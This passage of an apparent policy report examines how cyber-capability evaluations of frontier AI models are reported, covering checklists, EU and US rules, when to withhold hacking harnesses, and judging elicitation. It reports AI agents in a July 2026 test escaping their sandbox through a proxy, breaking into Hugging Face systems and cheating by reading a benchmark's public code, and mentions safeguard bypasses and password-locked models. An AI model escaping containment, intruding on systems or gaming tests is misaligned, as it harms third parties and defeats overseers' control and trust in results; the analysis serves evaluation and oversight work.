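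| Model variant and safeguards | Required, with gap to released model | Required | Access with or without safeguards; when findings expire | Version tested by outsiders | Model name, matched across sources | Version, host and safeguards |
| Scoring rule | Required | Required | Interpretation of scores | Metric | Metric and subset of tasks | Metric and rule for combining attempts |
| Elicitation work | Methods, in detail for full marks | Harness choices and their fit to the claim | Reasons for choices | Prompting method | Prompts, not effort | Every change, its reason and its effect |
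| Reason for withholding | Outside party must vouch | None required | Suggests redaction | No field | Shows the gap, not the reason | No field |

OpenAI's list fits hacking tests best, and STREAM has the strictest rules on omitted information. Neither lists internet access as a separate item. A publisher of cyber results could use OpenAI's six items, add one on internet access and adopt STREAM's rule for secret information.

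### What the law requires

These proposals are all voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show compliance in another way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. As the International Network notes, an appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Unlike the other laws described here, the appendix also sets a standard for elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adjusting the computing budget, the harness and the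 tools. Their elicitation must at least match the effort of the malicious actors they are worried about and the conditions in which people will use the model.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's performance, and it must include samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know the token budget behind a cyber score, while outsiders lack the information to interpret it.

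California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they deploy a new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, under which Mythos 5.1 is a Tier 1 model, is one such framework.

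The law covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It may not cover a model that only makes an ordinary criminal more effective.

SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This requirement resembles the last field in the table above, but it applies only to redactions. The law requires only a summary and doesn't mention harnesses, tools or attempts, so a developer that never included the token budget in its summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

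The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December under an agreement to replace most of the text with provisions modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement. The rules on what developers publish and may redact also largely follow California's. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

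The three sets of rules also cover models that a company uses only internally, since a company may use a model long before it publishes a system card. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, proposes one format for internal-use reports that would satisfy three regulatory frameworks, including the EU Code. These reports describe safeguards and remaining risks, and outsiders may never see them.

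### The burden of reporting

The most common objection to longer reports is that they take time from safety teams already working to tight commercial deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. They hope a template will even save developers time. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST reports strong indications from industry that standard formats would make it easier to write and read.

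For hacking tests, this reply is convincing for most fields. Software such as Inspect already logs each run, so evaluators can mostly copy the tool list, the limits and the number of attempts from the logs. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, describes most of the actions on its checklist as low-cost.

The burdens of rerunning tests and deciding what is safe to publish are harder to dismiss. STREAM has a criterion for results under alternative conditions, which requires running the test again. At AISI's figure of about $85 per run for recent Opus models, ten more runs on The Last Ones would cost about $850, and about five times as much for Mythos Preview. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a small evaluator testing several models may not be able to. The International Network leaves open which items an evaluator with little money should put first. Deciding what is safe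 to publish takes experts' time, however good the template is.

### Box-ticking

A developer could also fill in every field and still tell readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions. They prefer "Does it state whether the answer key was reviewed independently?" to "Does it describe how the test was developed?" They also had five people score two reports with a nearly final version, and clarified the wording based on the feedback. ISED warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues avoid grades and only show what is missing, which gives developers less to game but also less reason to improve.

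A better-founded version of this worry is that readers may mistake a top score for reporting for evidence of thorough testing. A developer that made no attempt to get around refusals, and explained why, can satisfy STREAM's criterion on safeguards. Staufer and colleagues would likewise give the top score to a report that says nobody reviewed the work and justifies the lack of review.

A STREAM score measures only the write-up. This is defensible, because an honest admission of limited elicitation lets readers discount the result. AISI's statement that it did no specific elicitation on two open models is more useful than a vague claim to have tried hard. But a procurement officer who sees a score of 90% is unlikely to remember what it measures. STREAM warns against using its scores directly to judge whether a model is safe, and anyone who publishes them should repeat the warning alongside.

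### Formats that age quickly

Reporting checklists reflect the tests in use when they were written. STREAM dates from August 2025 and OpenAI's playbook from May 2026. By September, OpenAI's experts were running Astra with up to 64 subagents, and neither checklist has a field for the number of subagents. A reporter could include it under "harness", but someone filling in the checklist mechanically would leave it out, and without it nobody can convert 41 hours of work into a cost.

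The usual reply is to issue new versions. McCaslin and colleagues call theirs "version 1" and expect to revise it, and Reuel and colleagues have set up a process for contributors to propose new fields. Revision can be quick when someone has a reason to do it. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks based on the third draft of the EU Code, and had replaced it by August 2025, about a month after the final Code came out. STREAM apparently still has no cyber extension more than a year after it appeared, which suggests that intending to revise is not enough.

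The EU Code instead uses the standard "state of the art", which changes as methods improve, so nobody has to amend the text when developers start using subagents or better compaction. But the standard is vague, and a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a plain harness and 300 turns met it in a given month. Outside experts who might settle the question would not see the evidence, because the full model report is not public.

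## Reasons to withhold offensive tooling, and ways to report without it

Most of these checklists and laws let publishers leave out sensitive details. A hacking harness, for example, is sensitive because it is a working tool as well as part of an experiment. But publishers also leave out facts that an attacker could hardly use, such as the number of attempts. Whether an omission is justified depends on the publisher's reason and whether it applies to the missing detail.

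### The case for withholding

The most serious reason to withhold a strong harness is that attackers can reuse it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that other people build on researchers' tools. They cite a July 2026 report that somebody had used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

A released harness can also become more dangerous without anyone changing its code, because users can connect it to a newer model. According to Happe and colleagues, the Cochise harness did 16 to 25 times better with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. An author's judgment in 2024 that a harness was too weak to do harm may therefore no longer hold two years later, even if it was correct at the time.

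Security researchers who find a dangerous software flaw normally tell the software's maker privately, wait for a patch and then publish. Happe and colleagues point out that this hardly works for a general-purpose harness, which doesn't target a particular flaw, so there is no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. The practice does work for results. A test on real software can turn up unpatched flaws, which is why OpenAI kept product names out of the Astra card.

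Publishers also worry that tasks they release will end up in training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), models may solve some capture-the-flag challenges because they saw public solutions in training. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Answers can also leak during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test escaped their isolated environment, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents read ExploitGym's paper and public code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag by cheating, because the public code makes it easy to work out.

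Harnesses are also commercial assets. XBOW, for example, sells security testing by agents like the ones in its published results, so a full description of those agents would help its competitors. A developer might similarly prefer not to show rivals how it gets the most out of its models.

It is often impossible to tell which of these reasons a publisher had. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited 54 papers that introduced hacking agents. Of these, 39% released their code and another 11% printed offensive prompts without the full code. Of the 27 papers that released neither, only four gave security as the reason or offered controlled access. The other 23 did not mention availability. Their authors may have been cautious, or they may never have tidied up the code for release.

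### The case for publishing

The best argument for publishing a harness is that it may contain mistakes nobody can find from the scores. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data an agent will read. In 39 of the 43 attacks, the harness never delivered the hidden instructions to the agent but still counted the run as an attack.

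The scoring was also wrong because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's own task. When Shaw rescored the same 258 runs by what the agent did with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One open model with a reported rate of 62.8% scored 0% in the corrected harness.

Shaw found these faults by reading the source code alongside the data, though the published percentages looked plausible. The audit covers a single benchmark, which tests whether agents can be tricked, not whether they can hack. But a hacking harness can have the same kinds of hidden fault, and a missed flag would make a model look safer than it is.

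Published code also helps researchers work out what a harness contributes. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) complain that hacking agents often bundle design, prompts and tools together, so nobody can tell how much each adds. Their harness is 630 lines of Python, short enough to read in one sitting. They also released full logs of its attacks on a practice network of Windows servers, so people without the 48 to 64 GB of memory needed to run the network can still study the attacks.

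Happe and Cito defend the release partly by arguing that the harness is so minimal that its offensive capability comes from the models. This is convincing for Cochise, but less so for a more elaborate harness. They cite earlier work in which harnesses improved the results of smaller models on networks of several machines. Criminals can run small open models on their own computers, where no company can cut them off, so a strong harness may help most in the cases that are hardest to police.

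The other defence of releasing harnesses, that malicious actors usually use off-the-shelf tools instead of building their own, seems more like an argument for caution, because a free, documented harness is an off-the-shelf tool.

Publication may also help defenders. Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish a flaw or tool openly to force defenders to act, known as "full disclosure", or to tell the vendor privately first. After the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety "will be solved in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender. According to Happe and colleagues, the company's preferred commercial model had refused to help analyse the attack because of its cyber safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model.

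That experience supports giving defenders access to models more than it supports publishing harnesses. There is little evidence that papers on hacking agents directly help defenders. In Happe and Cito's audit, 7% of the papers gave defensive advice specific to AI attackers, and another 24% gave general advice such as hardening systems.

Finally, developers judge their own models, so outsiders need a way to check those judgments. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), evaluations can inform decisions about risk only if their design, scoring and difficulty are clear and ideally open to inspection. This matters most when a company concludes that its model is not dangerous, because weak testing may have missed dangerous capabilities.

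### Which details would help an attacker

Much of the dispute goes away once the details are separated. The table runs from the least to the most hazardous.

| Detail | What an attacker gains | Reasons for withholding that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the harness | Almost nothing | None for a public harness; commercial secrecy for an unreleased one |
| Tool categories, such as debuggers | Nothing that a beginner's course doesn't teach | None |
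| Hours of elicitation work | A rough idea of the effort needed | Weak commercial secrecy |
| Token budget and attempts | A rough idea of what an attack costs | Very weak |
| Model variant and safeguards | Little, unless the variant is easy to misuse | Commercial secrecy for unreleased models |
| General prompts, such as "keep trying" | Little | Future tests may become less valid |
| Specialist prompts | Attack technique, or a way round refusals | Reuse by attackers; commercial secrecy |
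| Code of a strong harness | A working tool | Reuse by attackers; commercial secrecy |
| Full logs and solved tasks | Worked examples of attacks | Reuse by attackers; leaks into training data; sometimes unpatched flaws |
| Exploit code for unpatched flaws | A working attack on real systems | Reuse by attackers; unpatched flaws |

A token count reveals no attack technique, though it may show what an attack costs. Happe and Cito reported that each account the agent Cochise took over cost $0.11 on average with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.74 with Claude Opus 4.7. A criminal could learn from these figures that Gemini 3 Flash gives far better value. But the criminal could learn much the same thing by running both models for an hour, which would cost about $23 ($1.75 for Gemini 3 Flash and $21.35 for Claude Opus 4.7).

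Token budgets and run costs are more useful to defenders and governments than to attackers, because defenders and governments need to know who could afford an attack. AISI and CAISI already publish token budgets, and AISI publishes the cost of its cyber range runs, so it is hard to see a security reason for omitting the token cap from a system card.

A budget is more sensitive when a report also names the product attacked. Attackers who read that an agent broke a particular browser in 41 hours learn where to look and roughly how long to keep looking. A report can avoid this by withholding the product's name until the flaw is fixed, while still publishing the hours, tokens and number of attempts. The Astra card gives the hours but not the tokens or the number of attempts.

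Prompts vary too much for a single rule on disclosure. Lee and Brumley printed the whole ExploitBench prompt with no obvious harm. AISI withheld its system prompt in the transcript study, but it was concerned about the validity of future tests, not about helping attackers. There is more reason to withhold a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, since anyone can paste it into a chat window.

The usual practice of warning the maker before publishing would work for safeguard bypasses, because the model's developer can block them. Researchers don't seem to follow it. In nine of the 54 papers Happe and Cito audited, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the developer.

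Code for a strong harness is the hardest case, because there are good reasons both to publish it and to withhold it. An evaluator can at least describe the harness in words, as AISI did in its transcript study. Readers can then judge how hard the testers tried, but an attacker would still have to build the harness.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Biologists faced a similar problem earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts information from biological safety tests by who should see it. The Forum recommends wider sharing only if there is high confidence that the information will neither help anyone cause harm nor draw attention to a dangerous idea.

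| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, general methods, main findings, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, full threat models, model enhancements |
| 3 | People responsible for safeguarding the model | Exploitable weaknesses of a specific model, training data, private datasets |

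"Model enhancements" are techniques that raise a model's performance, such as harnesses and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). According to the Forum, publishing details of enhancements helps other experts interpret and reproduce a result, but might also help malicious actors get more out of the same model.

The Forum says in a footnote that its experts disagreed about publishing enhancements. Many were in favor, but there was not enough consensus to put enhancements in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. This is hard to reconcile with its summary table, which places even "high-level model enhancements" in the middle tier.

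Another difficulty is that the Forum wants evaluators to report their methods in full when they use a public benchmark, but does not explain what should happen when a company runs one in a private, carefully tuned harness. This would come up often in hacking tests, since ExploitBench and ExploitGym are both public.

The Forum also reports an argument that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the supporting details reveal less sensitive information and outsiders need them to check the claim. Applied to hacking, this argument would require Anthropic to disclose more to support its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below Tier 2 of its risk framework than OpenAI would to support its conclusion that Astra is Critical.

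The Forum does not seem to have produced the same tiers for hacking, either in its February 2026 cyber report or since. The report's chapters on capability thresholds and test methods don't sort information by audience. In the chapter on test methods, the Forum observes that developers elicit performance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, but it doesn't recommend the obvious remedy of publishing the elicitation methods.

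The biology tiers would need changes before anyone applied them to hacking. As CSIS points out, someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory, whereas a hacker with a good harness needs little more than a computer and access to a model. That makes harness code more hazardous in cyber than a comparable enhancement in biology. But vendors can patch software flaws, so publishers of cyber results can often release details later that they must withhold at first.

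The Forum already allows this kind of delay in its most restricted tier. It suggests evaluators could share a model's weakness more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

### Publishing part of the work, or publishing it later

Several research teams have found workable compromises. Shaw, for example, released the harness and method of the prompt-injection study but is withholding the full set of attacks and the results for each scenario until the archival version of the paper is public. This lets outsiders look for faults in the code now without giving attackers a ready-made collection of attacks.

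Other papers hold back vulnerabilities until they are public. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on mobile apps, uncovered 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities while it was being built and run. All 23 were reported to the apps' maintainers, and the paper describes only the ones that are already public. The release includes the harness, the 13 app environments, 495 automated checks, and runnable tasks for five of the disclosed flaws. Readers can inspect nearly all of the setup while the unpatched flaws stay private.

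Whether to withhold logs is less clear. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of general coding agents on XBOW's hacking benchmark, came with the harness code, the settings, tables covering every attempt and a few redacted transcripts. The researchers withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a collection of attack code. Happe and Cito released complete logs for Cochise, including every command the agent ran.

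Both teams attacked deliberately vulnerable practice systems. *Baselines* found no new flaws, so its logs would probably have taught attackers little. The stronger reason to withhold them may be that they contain solutions to the benchmark. Either way, the tables for every attempt are a good substitute, because readers can calculate pass@1, pass@k and cost from such tables without seeing any attack code.

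With a cryptographic commitment, a publisher can keep tasks private and still prove later which ones it used. Before the test, the publisher combines the task files with a long random string, runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256 to produce a short fingerprint, and posts the fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the tasks. When the publisher later releases the tasks and the random string, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Changing even one character would produce a different fingerprint.

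Shaw's harness records a SHA-256 fingerprint of the task set with every run. The fingerprint commits the publisher to that task set only if it is published or given to an outsider before the tasks are released.

A commitment can't show that the tasks were good or that the harness was strong. A publisher could also commit to five task sets and later reveal only the most flattering one. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event to close several such loopholes by combining hidden tasks, a standard harness, a rule that participants freeze and commit in advance, and compulsory release afterwards. Private tests alone resist leaks, but outsiders can't audit the results afterwards.

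*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that hides the evaluator's tasks from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator during the test. PySyft software enforces the agreed rules on who can see what, and the hardware encrypts the computer's memory.

The researchers used the system to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private version of a safety benchmark and on a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Neither test involved hacking. A hacking test would also need tools and target machines inside the protected environment. Because the system keeps the two parties' secrets private, readers would still depend on the published report for details of the harness and budget.

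### Outside reviewers and safety reviews

Another approach is to let trusted outsiders see what the public can't. After the July incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states near the start that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A statement like this takes one sentence and is much more useful than an unexplained gap.

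The arrangement also shows that an outside review can be independent but narrow. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent first left a message for other agents, and runs to 19 July, when an alert led the company to investigate. The reviewers therefore examined one week out of about ten, though it was probably the most important one.

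Happe and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a harness publish a safety review with it. The review should list the actions the harness will refuse, the actions it can't reliably refuse because the model is unpredictable, and what could happen if someone modified the code. They also want academic publishers to require a threat model.

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) comes close to such a review. It describes the safety properties of NeuroSploit, an open-source hacking harness that enforces authorisation, keeps records that reveal tampering and has special safety rules for industrial equipment. Readers can check the published files from the test runs against a fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them. The paper contains no attack code for unpatched flaws.

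The author also developed NeuroSploit and declares the conflict of interest. These properties protect honest testers, who might otherwise attack the wrong machine or be unable to prove what they did. The paper also presents them as constraints on misuse. This is doubtful for open-source software, because an attacker can delete the authorisation check. Happe and Cito found the same imbalance in their audit of 54 papers, of which 91% described safeguards for the experiment but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse of the tool.

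Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers over ethics. USENIX Security, the strictest of them, requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they have not mitigated. Happe and Cito expect authors to meet such rules mostly by improving their paperwork, and think they may still name dangers without reducing them.

### What became public after the July 2026 incident

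The July incident is an unusual chance to compare what a developer normally publishes about a cyber test with what it publishes when it has to explain one. The details came out over six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What became public about the setup |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an agent harness and did not know which model was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI named itself, ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned an unnamed pre-release model. Both models had reduced refusals, the usual filters were off, and network access was limited to installing software through an internal proxy |
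| 28 July | The unnamed model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The proxy was a product called Artifactory, which had a previously unknown flaw |
| 26 August | The agents had used very high reasoning effort, without OpenAI's production harness or system prompt. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's grader differed from the public one |

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison put the early documents in order. Hugging Face could describe only the harness in its first report, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its models until 20 July. OpenAI (2026) then called the second model "an even more capable pre-release model", which left readers unsure whether it was about to go on sale. OpenAI clarified this in an update a week later, as Fortune (2026) noted.

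OpenAI, for example, had good reason to delay naming the proxy software. On 21 July, it wrote only that it had reported a flaw in third-party software to the vendor. It named Artifactory on 28 July, and Fortune reported the next day that the vendor had confirmed a fix.

The internet-access field is harder to fill in than it looks. OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment" in which models were meant to be able only to install software packages, but the proxy could reach the internet, and the agents used it to get out of the environment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes a related case at Anthropic, where a contractor's capture-the-flag environment had live internet access although the prompt presented it as an offline simulation.

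Siddik complains that evaluators treat an agent's tools, network access and privileges as background detail. He proposes that they list the agent's tools, credentials and routes to the outside, and test those routes before the run. A publisher who has done this can report "we tried to reach the internet from the sandbox and failed", which is much more informative than "no internet access".

The grader matters most for anyone comparing scores. The public version of ExploitGym checks whether a model used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's internal version did not. In Wang and colleagues' results, dropping that check raises GPT-5.5's score from 13.4% to 23.4%. If OpenAI scored Astra without the check, Astra's 42.4% should be compared with the 23.4%, although the budgets also differ.

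The 198 unsolved tasks are also relevant to Epoch AI's index. ExploitGym's developers had told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution. Yet at least one of OpenAI's models had found a correct answer to each of the other 700 tasks, or 78%. The developers' estimate may have been too low, or the looser grader may have accepted answers that the public one would reject.

An attacker learns nothing useful from how OpenAI graded its tests or how many tasks its models had never solved, so OpenAI could have published both facts before it had an incident to explain.

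## Whether a reader can judge that elicitation was adequate

If a publisher withholds only what would help an attacker, readers know what the testers did but still have to decide whether it was enough to support the publisher's claim. AISI, for example, disclosed that it did no specific elicitation on two open-weight models. A developer might instead spend six months getting the best out of a model and describe the work in one line.

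The elicitation effort needed depends on the claim. One verified break-in is enough to support a claim that a model can break in, but a claim that it can't requires a thorough search.

### Two reports that both give 40%

Two institutes might each test a model on 50 hacking tasks, with four attempts per task, and publish a score of 40%. One institute's report might describe the setup only as "an agent in a sandbox".

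Report B gives much more detail. The model succeeded in 20% of attempts with a cap of 2 million tokens, 31% with 10 million and 40% with 50 million. The testers tried two harnesses, and the weaker one scored 34% at the largest budget. Two engineers worked on elicitation for four weeks. The 200 attempts at the largest budget resulted in 80 successes, 8 refusals and 112 other failures. The testers read 30 of those 112 failures and 20 of the successes. They found three failures caused by a broken tool and no cheating.

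A reader can use these details to estimate how far off the score might be. The last fivefold increase in budget added nine points, so the score was still rising at the cap. If the model had succeeded in all eight attempts it refused, the score would be 44%. The broken tool spoiled a tenth of the sampled failures, which suggests it spoiled about 11 of all 112. Success in those would raise the score further, to about 50%. The sample is small, though, and the tool could have spoiled as many as 30 attempts. The testers found no cheating in the sampled successes, which makes widespread cheating unlikely, but if one success in seven were a cheat, they would still have found none about 5% of the time.

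| Conclusion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve these tasks in about 40% of attempts | Only if the reader guesses the scoring rule and trusts the scorer | Supported, apart from some possible cheating |
| A larger budget would raise the score | No evidence | Supported |
| Refusals caused most of the failures | Can't tell | Ruled out |
| The model is better than one that scored 35% elsewhere | Not supported | Supported only if the other model had the same setup |
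| The model could not reach 70% with more work | Not supported | Not supported |

Both reports fail on the last row. Report B documents two harnesses and four weeks of work, but nobody knows what a third harness or a fifth week would have added. More elicitation sometimes adds a great deal. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that the published success rate on the InterCode hacking tasks was up to 40%, and that a later team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation.

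The testing in Report A may even have been better. Perhaps the testers tried ten harnesses over three months and 40% is close to the model's limit. Missing detail is a reason for readers to withhold judgement, but it isn't evidence that the work was poor.

### Failures that more work could fix

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for deciding when elicitation is good enough. They are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first.

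Testers following the guidelines keep one set of tasks for development and another for the final score. They first give the model basics such as training in following instructions, the best available harness, a command line and a way to handle long tasks. Then they read the failures on the development tasks and sort them into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
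| Spurious: an easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or the harness cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the development tasks, then let failures in the final test stand |
| Tradeoff: a fix for this task may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it during development and let later failures stand |

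The guidelines also let testers stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either addressed all the major types of failure or fixed the top five causes and found that new ones keep appearing.

METR counts giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. That would include Claude Opus 4.7's early stops on ExploitGym, except where the model was right that a flaw could not be exploited. In the joint testing exercise, the prompt that named the wrong file was simply a bug. In Report B, the refusals and the broken tool would both count as spurious. Under METR's procedure, the testers would either repair and rerun those attempts or count them as successes and report about 50%.

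Testers still have to decide which failures are spurious, and a company that wants a low score has a reason to call spurious failures real. METR therefore suggests checking whether people without special expertise can spot and correct the failure, and whether the same mistake recurs in the same direction. METR also treats it as a sign of gaming if the score falls significantly after testers exclude or rerun attempts.

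That last warning is less reliable now that models sometimes cheat, because an honest review of successes can lower a score a lot, as it did with METR's own estimate for GPT-5.4. The guidelines allow for false successes but call for specific evidence before a tester discards one.

The most useful part for an outside reader is the declaration at the end, where the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to improve on the score significantly. It addresses adequacy directly, unlike a list of settings. It can also turn out to be wrong, and METR recommends that a second team try to beat the score. None of the system cards compared above includes such a declaration for its cyber tests.

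METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. It doesn't seem to have published a second edition. It has since urged the US institute that later became CAISI to expand its guidance on elicitation. It has also published an October 2025 review of OpenAI's experiments on its open-weight gpt-oss models, with METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and the rising budget curves, which show whether more tokens would help but not whether a better harness would. Neither organisation appears to have published a scale for measuring elicitation effort.

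*The Elicitation Game* comes closer to measuring how well elicitation works. The researchers trained language models to reveal an ability only when given a password, so they knew what each model could do. They then tried to bring out the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples or writing the first words of its answer worked reasonably well, but adjusting its internal signals as it ran was ineffective.

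An evaluator could calibrate its own procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden ability, as METR suggested in 2024. Readers would learn more from "our procedure recovered 90% of a hidden ability" than from "four weeks of engineering". However, an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody has learned to use. Outside testers also usually can't fine-tune an unreleased model, so they lack the method that worked best.

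### Judging adequacy from the text alone

Also in 2024, an outside critic compared the leading developers' reports on dangerous capabilities and described their elicitation as quite basic. The critic still credited Anthropic with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic had not explicitly said it used the technique, but its discussion of elicitation seemed to imply it.

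That reading was too generous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several answers), which might have produced "slightly better model performance". Anthropic attributed the discovery to its first review of its own compliance with the policy, so the outside criticism may not have prompted the admission.

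Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal because its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. This is reasonable if the gap was small, but the announcement gives no measurement to support the word "slightly". Readers had to take the size of the gap on trust, as they had earlier with the techniques.

Later critics had better evidence because somebody had retested the same models. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 was small compared with the gap between Anthropic's elicitation and METR's. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone.

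In a cyber case from the same critique, Meta concluded from low scores that its evaluations ruled out dangerous capabilities, but other researchers raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. According to Petrov and Volkov, the 5% was for buffer overflows, a common memory error, and Google's Project Zero reached 100% with "straightforward agent modifications". AI Lab Watch adds that the model didn't in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence did not support it.

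A careful reader can spot a missing technique if the publisher has been reasonably frank, but can't tell how much the technique would have mattered. Combining published scores, as Epoch AI did for Mythos Preview, doesn't help either, because every score may come from weak elicitation.

### Palisade's competitions

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI, proposed opening elicitation to anyone who wanted to try it. In March 2025 they ran AI tracks at two capture-the-flag competitions with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges.

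The first, *AI vs. Humans*, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and 6 AI teams solved at least one challenge. The organisers used only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks, which a competitor can solve without connecting to another machine. They used their own earlier agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges.

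The second, *Cyber Apocalypse*, had 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents in total. The table gives results for the agents whose development Petrov and Volkov describe.

| Agent | Development work | *AI vs. Humans* (20 tasks) | *Cyber Apocalypse* (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a security startup | About 500 hours on a custom harness | 19 | 20 |
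| Imperturbable, one individual | 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard harness with a hacking prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Harness from earlier research | 14 | 2 |

Four of the seven agents in the first competition solved 19 of the 20 tasks, so outsiders easily beat the organisers' forecast, which was the closest thing to a published score. Even React&Plan, the type of agent the organisers had used to set the difficulty, solved 14 tasks, so the result was surprising partly because they had misjudged how hard the tasks were.

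Hours of work are a poor guide to whether elicitation was adequate. In the first competition, 17 hours and 500 hours of work produced the same score, but probably only because the tasks were too easy to separate the two agents. On the harder set, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's Claude Code, which had matched CAI's score a week earlier. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade's harness was not designed for. An institute that tested only Palisade's agent would have reported 8%, while CAI reached 32%. A reader who knew only that Palisade's agent had scored 95% on the previous test would have had no reason to doubt the 8% result.

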